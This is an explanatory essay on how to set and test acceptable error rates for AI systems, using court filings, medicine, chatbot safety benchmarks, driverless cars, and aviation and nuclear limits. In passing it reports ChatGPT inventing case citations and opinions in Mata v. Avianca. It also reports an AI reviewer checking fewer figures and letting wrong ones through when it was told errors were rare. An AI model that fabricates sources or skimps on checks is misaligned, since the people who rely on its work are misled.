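A good record also made a later error more likely to mislead people. In the first experiment, 24 people talked to a chatbot that had been right four times and then argued for a false answer. Their confidence shifted towards the false answer by about 46 points. The shift was about 23 points for 21 people whose chatbot had been right only half the time. These groups are small, and comparing a perfect record with 50% accuracy doesn't show how people would respond if a model improved from 97% to 99%.

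Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how much a sensible person would check an AI's drafts. Suppose that finding an error in a draft takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600. Under some simplifying assumptions, checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that level, people who know the true error rate check just enough to let errors through in 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI gets 20% of them wrong or 2%. A better AI saves them time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until it is good enough that they can stop checking.

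People who overestimate the AI's accuracy let more errors through. If the true error rate is 20% and they believe it is 2%, they check for about 4 minutes instead of 16 and miss errors in 8.5% of drafts, ten times as many as if they knew the true rate. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer instead of people. When told that the briefs contained a tenth as many errors as they did, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

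Complacency can add only a limited amount of harm. In the ordinary court filing, *r*(1 − *c*) is 0.27. If every lawyer acted on every answer without any checks, it would rise to 1, and harm would be 3.7 times greater. Even then, a model with a tenth of the old error rate would do less harm than before. With thorough checks, however, *r*(1 − *c*) is only 0.009 and could rise 111-fold. Complacency is therefore most dangerous where regulators or employers have accepted a high error rate because they expect careful checking. If those checks caught 90% of errors instead of 99%, the harm would be ten times the budget.

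### Factual errors in law, news and medicine

The best-known factual errors by AI in law are citations of cases that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When their opponents questioned the citations, the lawyers produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

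The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since recorded 2,334 such cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, *ABA Journal*, 23 November 2026). His database (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*) normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on material an AI made up. The count therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and no one can convert it into an error rate without knowing how many filings used AI. Charlotin thinks the number is small, all things considered.

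The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. Meanwhile, use of AI has grown. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged about 1% as containing AI-written text in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. If the decline is real, lawyers and litigants haven't become careless enough to cancel out the improvement in the models, at least for fake citations.

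Other legal errors are harder to catch. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that AI's legal errors range from fake cases to arguments that quietly hurt the client. Anyone can look up a citation, so *c* could be close to 1 for a fake case. But if a model overlooks a precedent that decides the matter, the text doesn't show the omission, and Williams points out that the only way to find it is to redo the research. Williams also cites tests in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17–33% of questions. Newer models have since overtaken the ones those tools used, and an unsupported answer isn't necessarily false. Even so, a rate a hundred times lower would be too high, or nearly so, for the ordinary filing in the table.

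The most widely cited figure for news comes from a 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists assessed the answers of AI assistants, and Oliveira and colleagues report that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Some of these problems were misquoted or invented sources, and others were answers that blurred fact and opinion, so the share with a significant false statement was at most 45% and probably well below it. An editor who wanted to republish the answers might reject every one that had a significant problem, while a reader who only wanted to know who won an election would mind some of the problems much more than others.

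In medical studies, the measured error rate depends heavily on the questions and the grading. Chanda and colleagues tested the language model GPT-5 on two sets of questions about skin disease. It got 7.3% wrong when it could choose from a list that included the right answer, an aid doctors rarely have at work. It got 22.9% wrong when it had to write its own answers to questions based on recently published cases.

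In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) counted a claim as an error if it contradicted European heart disease guidelines. A language model answered 160 questions, and a second model checked each claim against the guidelines. Over repeated runs, the checker flagged 606 claims. The researchers reviewed these by hand and found that only 284 were errors, so relying on the checker alone would have roughly doubled the reported count. Most of the other flagged claims were the checker's mistakes, and some matched a different source or another edition of the guidelines.

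After the system rewrote the claims that the checker had flagged, genuine errors in the final answers fell to 1.7%. The rewriting had introduced 35% of the remaining errors. Whoever sets a threshold should specify whether it applies to claims or to whole answers. If each claim had a 1.7% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims would have a 29% chance of containing at least one error.

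### Letting a model decline to answer

A model can avoid some errors by admitting that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing, because a guess might be right. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model with confidence *p* should then expect an answer to score

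$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, a target of 75% a penalty of 3, and a target of 90% a penalty of 9.

The penalty is the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one, so the reliance model can supply it. A wrong answer in the ordinary court filing does 27 units of harm on average. If a right answer saves the lawyer 45 minutes, or 3 units, the penalty should be 9 and the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. For the novelist, a wrong answer does 0.1 units of harm. If a right answer is worth 1 unit, the model should answer whenever it is more than about 9% sure.

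Declining to answer can greatly reduce the measured error rate. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 30 wrong. If it instead declines the 100 questions it is least sure about, 25 of which it would have got wrong, its error rate falls from 3% to under 0.6% (5 errors in 900 answers), but its users lose 75 right answers. The change is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than 3 times as bad as a right one is good, so it would benefit the lawyer but not the novelist.

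An acceptance threshold for a model that can decline questions needs both a maximum error rate among the answers it gives and a minimum share of questions it must answer. Without that minimum, a model that declined every question would pass. Testers also have to report how they treated refusals and hedging. Masimov and colleagues told their model to answer without hedging so that vague wording couldn't hide errors. Their figures therefore don't show how it would perform if it were free to decline.

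The method depends on whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. People's confidence did not match theirs in one of the film experiments, where participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, which amounts to a confidence target of 50%. Those who could consult the AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 points and declined only 2% of the questions. They were right 17% of the time and would have earned more by declining every question. An equally overconfident model would also answer far too often.

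### Whether users should set their own thresholds

Because the acceptable error rate depends so much on the use, there is a good case for letting the user set it. A lawyer knows how much a mistake would harm the client and who will read the draft before it goes to court, but the developer doesn't. Lijo takes this view and reports a break-even point instead of choosing a threshold. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only when an error takes less than 600 minutes to correct. Each user can compare that figure with their own stakes, much as Jeffrey wanted the veterinarian and the physician to do with the vaccine.

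Users need to know the error rate, but they can't see it. The American Bar Association advises lawyers to check AI output in proportion to the tool and the task, and under New York's model court rule, they should understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations". Williams finds that the evidence they need hardly exists. Studies measure how often particular tools fail at one point in time, but not how serious the failures are or how easily a lawyer would notice them. The state's bar association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks are not available, yet legal aid programmes are expected to track their own error rates.

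Few users could verify that a tool's error rate is low enough. By Lijo's calculation, being 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85% would require checking 352 drafts and finding no errors. For the 0.04% limit in the ordinary court filing, the number is about 8,100. Everyday experience is a poor substitute for such checks because users seldom learn which answers were wrong. Without that feedback, participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one.

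Each side is right about part of the formula. Users are usually better placed to estimate the loss, and a developer or independent tester is better placed to measure the error rate for each kind of task. Estimates of *r* and *c* should come from experiments, because people are poor judges of their own vigilance. Users who bear the losses themselves, as the novelist does, can reasonably decide for themselves using the published rates. A lawyer's client or a nurse's patient doesn't get to make that choice, so somebody other than the user should set a minimum standard, which a cautious professional could make stricter.

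The New York court system's AI policy for its judges and staff describes general-purpose AI tools as not suitable "for legal writing and legal research" because they may invent citations, and it treats tools for tasks such as translation and transcription as less sensitive. Staff don't have to estimate an error rate themselves. But the policy doesn't give an error rate at which a tool would become suitable, so a developer with a much better model would not know how accurate the model had to be.

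## Choosing what to compare a system with: people, other systems or a fixed limit

A court system could require a legal research tool to make fewer mistakes than a junior lawyer, fewer than rival tools, or fewer than a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000 answers. These baselines can produce very different thresholds for the same tool.

### Which people to compare with

The people a system affects usually want to know what would happen without it, so the natural baseline is whoever, if anyone, would otherwise do the job. Where patients wait months for a dermatologist, the alternative to a melanoma-detection program may be no examination, so a program that performs worse than a dermatologist could still save lives.

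The right comparison also depends on whether the people who do the job now already use AI. A program that got 78% of questions right by itself would beat the unaided physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study (71%) but not those helped by an AI system (83%). A clinic whose doctors already had such help would therefore become less accurate if the program replaced them.

An average can be a poor guide to what most people can do. Suppose 90% of drivers have one crash per million miles, the other 10% have ten, and all of them drive equally far. The average is 1.9 crashes per million miles. A driverless car that had 1.5 would be safer than the average but more dangerous than 90% of drivers. Using the best human performer as the baseline is too strict. If a melanoma program had to match the best dermatologist in the country, patients who will never see that dermatologist would lose a program that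 might have helped them.

### Driverless cars and the average driver

In 2017, a German government ethics commission concluded that licensing driverless cars is justifiable only if they promise to do less harm than human drivers. Engineers call this condition a positive risk balance. If human drivers have *B* crashes per million miles and a car must be *k* times as safe, its highest acceptable crash rate is

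$$B/k$$

Proposals for *k* differ widely, and Koopman and Widen (2024) discuss several in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. A 2017 report by Kalra and Groves popularised the idea that society should deploy driverless cars once they are 10% better than human drivers, because more people would die while waiting for a better car. Liu and colleagues (2018) surveyed 499 people and concluded that the cars would have to be four to five times as safe for the risk to be tolerable, and about a hundred times as safe for it to be broadly acceptable.

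The table applies these proposals to crashes that injure someone. Human drivers have 3.77 of these crashes per million miles in the parts of American cities where Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis.

| Required safety | Highest acceptable rate (injury crashes per million miles) |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3.77 |
| 10% fewer crashes | 3.39 |
| 4 to 5 times as safe | 0.75 to 0.94 |
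| 100 times as safe | 0.04 |

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. They therefore meet every standard in the table except the last. Their rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% below the human rate, making them about 19 times as safe on that measure. At the American average of one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would have had about four deaths over the same distance, which is too few to compare death rates precisely.

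An independent study supports Waymo's main claim but finds a smaller difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, counted crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. On this measure the cars were about 3.2 times as safe, so they would fail a requirement to be four times as safe. The survey did not ask about either measure specifically, so anyone who takes a multiple from it must still decide which crashes to count.

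A regulator who compared raw crash counts would have made driverless cars look much worse than they are, because driverless car companies had to report even minor scrapes, whereas about half of all human crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported. The IIHS researchers estimated that only 22% of 736 driverless crashes on public roads were serious enough for a typical driver to report.

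The baseline also changes from place to place. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of Phoenix where Waymo operates and 6.71 in San Francisco. A self-driving car with 3 per million miles in both cities would pass in San Francisco and fail in Phoenix. The looser threshold is reasonable if San Francisco's streets are harder to drive on, but if its drivers are just worse, pedestrians there may wonder why they should accept a more dangerous car than Phoenix would allow. Baselines differ between countries too. The UK has one road death per 192 million miles, so an "average driver" threshold for deaths would be 2.6 times as strict there as in the United States.

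### The careful and competent driver

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim to make authorised driverless vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The UK Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes this as the existing legal benchmark for human driving. The benchmark excludes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, whose crashes count towards the average crash rate.

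Nobody knows the crash rate of careful and competent drivers, because police record crashes but not how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. Waymo gives this as a reason for comparing its crash record with that of all human drivers. In separate tests of how well its cars avoid collisions, it uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, considers this too simple because the model only covers what happens once a conflict is visible. A careful driver might have slowed down near a playground before then.

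The British standard therefore works better for judging behaviour than for setting a crash rate. The government's draft contains ten principles, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a summary by the law firm CMS of a consultation that closed in September 2026. The principles include vehicle control, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. Assessors can judge whether a car handled a particular junction as a careful driver would, but they may disagree, and good behaviour at a thousand junctions doesn't establish how often the car will crash.

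### What a good average can hide

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, accept that driverless cars should do no more harm overall than human drivers, but argue that this is not enough.

They first object that the usual comparison favors a new robotaxi, which drives on city streets in fine weather, over an average that includes 12-year-old cars, snow and dangerous rural roads. In Pennsylvania alone, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. That difference is as large as the safety margin that Liu and colleagues' respondents would tolerate.

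Waymo deals with part of this problem by leaving motorways out of its human baseline and weighting the rest towards the areas where its cars drive most. It can't yet adjust for the time of day. With the reinsurer Swiss Re, it has also compared its insurance claims with those of people driving the latest models, a stricter baseline than people driving the mix of cars now on the road.

Comparing automated cars with the average driver can hide harm done by the automation if those cars also have newer safety equipment. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis in which early users of one automated driving feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than with it off. They still crashed much less than the average American driver, because their cars had safety equipment that most others lacked. The right baseline was therefore the same car with the feature off.

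A good average can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Koopman gives an extreme example in which driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have run red lights. Most people would not accept this, even with 30,000 fewer deaths. Waymo's record shows no sign of such a shift among the main groups of road users. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% below the human baseline, while those that injured cyclists were 86% below it and those that injured motorcyclists 82%. But these figures are too broad to show whether a smaller group, such as children getting off school buses, faces a higher risk.

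The third objection concerns negligence. A driver who kills someone by running a red light can't escape conviction by pointing to 40 years without a crash, and Koopman and Widen think the same principle should apply to a computer. They would also count crashes for which the other driver was mainly to blame. A robotaxi that often braked for no apparent reason might be hit from behind twice as often as other cars without ever being legally at fault. In practice, *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, reports that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers. But the company has had several recent recalls, and federal officials have investigated specific incidents (CBT News) of a kind that would be hard to detect in an average.

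Koopman proposes setting several thresholds and requiring a car to pass them all, so a very low crash rate would not make up for running red lights. The car would have to cause no more harm overall than human drivers, avoid substantially increasing the risk to any identifiable group, obey traffic rules unless it had a good reason not to, and be as good at defensive driving as a competent professional.

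Separate thresholds can lead to more deaths, however. If the makers of the imaginary fleet delayed it for a year to fix its behaviour at school crossings, 30,000 more people would die that year. Koopman concedes that his approach may save fewer lives at first, but thinks the public won't accept the cars without it. The case for a separate threshold is much stronger when the fault is specific and quick to fix. It is also stronger when the people who bear the extra risk gain little from the technology, as with pedestrians who can't afford a robotaxi.

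### Whether the human standard is too low

Critics disagree about how much safer than human drivers driverless cars should have to be. The headline of Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) presents beating human drivers as a modest achievement. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of American road safety officials complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Both can be right, because a car may be safe enough to replace today's drivers but less safe than it reasonably could be.

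A per-mile threshold also doesn't account for how many miles people travel. If driverless cars had 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, but were so cheap and convenient that people travelled 30% further, total deaths would rise by 4%. Some of the new passengers might otherwise have taken a train or bus, which is safer than a car. Koopman therefore wants regulators to consider deaths per person as well as deaths per mile. A rise in total deaths would not be enough on its own to reject the cars, because the extra journeys also have value.

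### Grading a system against other systems

Many uses of AI have no obvious human baseline. Nobody knows how often people would agree to help a stranger with a violent crime, and it isn't clear why a chatbot should be allowed to match that rate. Testers can instead compare one AI system with others.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, does this for chatbots. It measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to prompts designed to elicit one (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). Version 1.0 covers 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm and hate. A set of AI models classifies the answers, and people check a small share of them.

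The testers set the grades using a reference score, which is the second-best score among systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) whose parameters are relatively open for others to use. The table shows the grades when the reference system gives 4% unacceptable answers and when it gives 20%.

| Grade | Rule | Reference of 4% | Reference of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
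| Excellent | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference | At most 2% | At most 10% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 2–6% | 10–30% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference | 6–12% | 30–60% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 12% or more | 60% or more |

Under MLCommons's grading method, a chatbot that gave bad answers to a quarter of the prompts would be rated Good if the best accessible systems gave bad answers to a fifth. At least two accessible systems will always be rated Good or better, however dangerous all of them are. Only the Excellent grade has a fixed limit, and no system met it when MLCommons published the method.

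Relative grades have the advantage of showing what developers can achieve with current technology, and they become stricter as the reference systems improve. If the reference systems' rate of unacceptable answers fell from 4% to 2%, a chatbot still at 4% would drop from Good to Fair. Relative grades are also less sensitive to mistakes by the models that classify the answers. These classifiers often label safe answers as unsafe, but they do the same with the reference systems' answers, so much of the error cancels out. Under a fixed limit, the error remains. If the classifiers wrongly flagged one safe answer in 200, a perfectly safe chatbot would score about 0.5% and miss the Excellent grade.

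Ghosh and colleagues want the overall grade to help non-specialists decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. A relative grade helps a buyer who has already decided to get a chatbot choose a comparatively safe one, but a school can't use it to judge whether any of them is safe enough for its pupils.

### Marginal risk and a rising baseline

Comparisons can also focus on a new system's marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with the system and the risk under some baseline. For example, if criminals can already find a set of instructions in any library, a chatbot that repeats them may add little risk. A related principle in European transport regulation, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the state of the art.

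AI developers who use marginal risk don't agree on the baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list comparisons with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the developer's previous model and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk grows unnoticed because the baseline keeps moving.

Suppose the yearly risk of some disaster is 1%, and a regulator allows each new model to raise it by up to a tenth of its current level. If every model uses the full allowance, the first raises the risk to 1.1% and the second to 1.21%. After ten models it is 2.6%, and after twenty it is 6.7%, although every model has passed. If the regulator had kept the original 1% as its baseline, the limit would have stayed at 1.1% and the second model would have failed.

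Tests that measure only the risk each model adds to what its rivals already pose can also pass every model, even when withdrawing all of them might prevent an attack. If two companies both offer a model that can help someone make a weapon, withdrawing just one would make little difference, because the attacker would use the other.

Marginal risk is still the right measure of what one decision will change. A hospital that replaces its dosing software should care whether patients will suffer more errors than they do now. To prevent risk from growing gradually, the baseline needs a fixed date, and the total risk from all the systems should also have a limit. That limit can't come from another comparison with the latest system.

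### Fixed limits in aviation and nuclear power

The best-known fixed limit in engineering is one in a billion (10<sup>−9</sup>). The US Federal Aviation Administration used it in 1988 guidance for failures that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and landing safely. The limit applies per flight hour to each type of catastrophic failure, though it is often quoted as the acceptable rate of crashes.

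Later guidance explains where the number came from. Airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of their systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators decided that new aircraft should do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft had about 100 potential catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them:

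$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The fixed limit therefore began as a comparison with past performance. It is fixed because regulators did not loosen it when manufacturers built more aircraft or when a competitor's aircraft was worse.

The safety principles of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation set two limits for a person's annual risk of death from accidents at a nuclear site, a level of one in 10,000 and an objective of one in a million. The operator must reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which in practice means adopting a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. Inspectors would not normally press for further improvements once the risk is below one in a million, but the duty still applies below that level.

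Units can change the meaning of such limits. Ziosi and colleagues give the two British figures per plant-year, but the regulator gives them as the yearly risk to an individual. If 100,000 people lived near a plant and each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of dying from an accident there, ten would be expected to die each year. A limit of one death per 10,000 plant-years would be 100,000 times as strict.

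According to Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, American regulators require nuclear operators to show that the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a large release of radiation below one in a million. A country with 100 reactors that only just met the first limit should expect one damaged core every century. With 1,000 such reactors, it should expect one every ten years, even though every reactor still complied.

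### How people have justified fixed limits

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed judging which risks are acceptable by looking at the risks people already accept. He compared the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as flying, skiing and driving with their economic benefits. People seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with similar benefits. The risk they accepted also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

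This method, known as revealed preference, has the advantage of using what people actually do, but it assumes that they know the risks and have a real choice. Someone who drives to work because there is no bus has not necessarily decided that the danger is acceptable. Comparing driverless cars with average drivers relies on reasoning similar to Starr's, because it treats the current number of road deaths as one that society has agreed to.

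Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested this assumption in 1978 by asking people directly. Their 76 participants, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They generally considered current risks too high, and the risks they perceived had little relation to the benefits. However, the level of risk they said would be acceptable rose with the benefits. This suggests that people put up with many risks they don't consider acceptable, although 76 members of one organisation are not a representative sample of the public.

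Stated preferences have the opposite weakness, because people can ask for more safety in a survey without giving anything up. Those who hoped for driverless cars a hundred times as safe as human drivers might answer differently if that meant ten more years of ordinary road deaths. But researchers can use surveys to ask about technologies with no history and to learn which features of a risk matter to people.

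A third approach weighs the costs of safety against its benefits. Suppose an extra sensor costs £500 per car and would prevent one death for every 10,000 cars, or £5 million per death prevented. A regulator who valued preventing a death at £2 million and simply compared the two figures would not require the sensor. A rule that required spending up to three times the benefit, as a version of ALARP might, would make it compulsory. The assumptions in this calculation are explicit, but it depends on knowing the probability that the sensor will prevent a death, and it leaves out whether the people who pay for the sensor are the ones it protects. Ziosi and colleagues regard cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to settings where safety is critical and uncertainty is high, as it is for the most capable AI models.

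### Applying fixed limits to AI

Most of these methods work for driverless cars because their harms are familiar and miles driven are a sensible unit. Chatbots have no such obvious unit, and a limit per answer doesn't account for the number of answers. At a billion answers a day, aviation's limit of one in a billion would allow a death every day, so a limit for chatbots should also cover the total harm over a year.

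The aviation method also assumes that engineers can list the ways a system might fail and estimate how often each will happen. They can do this reasonably well for pumps and valves. For software, aviation regulators require more rigorous development and checking when an error would have worse consequences, rather than relying on a failure probability. The method is even harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can list everything a user might ask it or every way it might answer wrongly.

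ALARP is easier to transfer because it still requires improvements when nobody can estimate a risk exactly. If a developer could halve the number of dangerous answers with a cheap filter, it should install the filter even if its model already did better than every competitor's. But someone must be able to tell whether the developer has overlooked a reasonable measure, as the British nuclear regulator does when it reviews each plant's safety case. ALARP also needs an upper limit on risk, or a developer could release a very dangerous model on the grounds that making it safer would cost too much.

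Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks is useful even if his factor of 1,000 is not. A passenger chooses to get into a driverless taxi, but the cyclist next to it has not chosen the risk, and neither has anyone who might catch a virus made with an AI model's help. Limits on the risks to these people should be stricter, but there is no accident record from which to calculate a limit for the virus.

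## Testing whether a system meets the threshold

As in the earlier hospital example, a model that gets 3 of 100 test questions wrong may not meet a 3% limit, because it may have been lucky on the test. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at a stated level of confidence. For 3 errors in 100, the bound at 95% confidence is about 7.6%. A cautious hospital would pass the model only if the bound was below 3%, which would take at least 99 questions, even if the model made no errors.

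### How many trials a pass requires

The calculation is easiest for a test with no failures. If a system's true failure rate is δ and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is $(1-\delta)^n$. To show with confidence 1 − α that the rate is below δ, testers need this chance to be no greater than α, so they need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-\delta)}$$

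Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is no higher than 5% takes 59 trials without a failure. A limit of 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 50% more trials. A system that fails once can still meet the 1% limit at 95% confidence, but only in a test of at least 473 trials. With two failures, the test needs at least 628.

A 95% confidence level means that a system exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. If every system developers submitted were slightly worse than the limit, a few would still pass, and every pass would be a mistake.

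Short tests also reject good systems. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% makes half the errors a 1% limit allows, but it would pass a 299-question test that allows no errors only 22% of the time. A 1,700-question test that allows up to 10 errors would be just as unlikely to pass a model at the 1% limit, but it would pass the better model about 76% of the time.

Showing that failures are very rare takes an impractical number of trials. For example, showing that a model is 99.999% reliable ("five nines") takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of up to 156. They tested three language models on some school maths problems whose details could be varied, found that the models failed systematically on particular versions, and sampled those versions more heavily. This method depends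 on knowing which inputs are likely to cause failures, which is easier for school maths than for everything people ask a chatbot.

### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes making a test of this kind part of regulation. In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it, such as the amount of glare a camera must cope with. Levy and Perl regard the choice of an acceptable probability as a value judgement that engineers can't derive and developers shouldn't make for themselves. In the second stage, the developer runs a statistical test, and the system earns a certificate only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the authority's limit.

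The proposal has two advantages over the EU AI Act, which requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without specifying it. The authority must state the threshold as a number before anyone sees the results. The test also requires no access to the system's internal workings, so an independent laboratory can repeat it to check the certificate.

Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an emergency braking system that recognises pedestrians in camera images. They take their limit from aviation, 10<sup>−9</sup> per operating hour, and treat it as a budget to divide among different conditions:

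$$\sum_i \omega_i \, P(\text{failure} \mid \varepsilon_i) \le \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is a condition, such as glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise, and $\omega_i$ is how often the car encounters it. Suppose noise is always present and the lens is scratched 1% of the time. A failure rate of 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> with a scratched lens would then use a fifth of the budget, while the same rate under ordinary noise would use 20 times the budget.

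The test starts from images that the system classifies correctly. For each image, the software makes many slightly altered copies and records the highest score that the system gives to any wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to these scores and calculates how likely a wrong answer is to score high enough to cause an error. It then averages the results over all the images and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For a margin of *t*, the inequality requires

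$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

Levy and Perl don't give the required sample size for their own example, though they note that developers can calculate it in advance. The table compares that sample size with the one required by the simpler test that allows no failures.

| Limit | Confidence | Trials without a failure | Trials for a Hoeffding margin as small as the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 | 600 |
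| 1% | 95% | 299 | About 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 95% | About 3,000 | About 1.5 million |
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 99% | 4.6 billion | About 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

A computer that checked a million images a second would finish the 4.6 billion trials in 77 minutes, provided that many independent images of pedestrians were available. The Hoeffding version would take the same computer about 73,000 years, so requiring it at a threshold of 10<sup>−9</sup> would rule out every model. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and might force developers to abandon models that are safe enough.

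#### The bell curve

Fitting a bell curve to the scores of a few hundred altered copies of each image, instead of testing many more copies, can badly misestimate the probability of a rare error. A few hundred copies are enough to estimate the average and the standard deviation, but they contain almost no information about very rare events. If an error requires a score six standard deviations above the average, a normal distribution puts its probability at about one in a billion. Another common distribution, Student's *t* with 10 degrees of freedom, puts it at about 1 in 38,000, and a statistical test on a few hundred scores would often fail to tell the two distributions apart.

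Levy and Perl require a check that the scores fit a normal distribution, and they report that language models' scores often fail it when testers add random typing errors. In one such experiment, the method's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true figures. An error of that size is small enough for a limit of 5%, but it is 1.7 million times larger than a limit of 10<sup>−9</sup>.

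If the scores don't fit, one proposed fallback is to redefine the conditions until they do, for example by replacing words with synonyms instead of adding typing errors. This undermines the first stage, in which the authority was supposed to choose conditions because they matter in use, and a certificate based on synonyms is little help to people who make typing errors.

#### Hours and images

The limit in the braking example is a rate per hour, but the test measures a rate per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If every misread image caused a failure and the errors were independent, the limit per image would have to be about 10<sup>−14</sup>, and even the simpler test would need about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> trials. In reality, consecutive images are nearly identical, most contain no pedestrian, and a car might brake safely after misreading one image.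 The right limit per image could therefore be much higher, but somebody has to work it out before the certificate can support any claim about failures per hour.

The test also starts only from images the system has classified correctly, so a system that failed to recognise one pedestrian in 20 in perfect conditions could still earn the certificate. An authority would need a separate limit on these ordinary errors, because the method measures how well correct answers stay correct under disturbances. Levy and Perl present the example as a proof of concept and did not test a real braking system.

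### A 5% limit for reviewing tenders

A test can be small enough to carry out when the limit is looser. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a government pilot in which the language model GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score suppliers' bids. The paper uses the pilot to illustrate a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

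Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so Lee and colleagues measured how often the two reviewers were inconsistent. On 200 synthetic cases, the rate was 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person paired with the AI. They report that the system met the 5% limit with 95% confidence and could safely be adopted.

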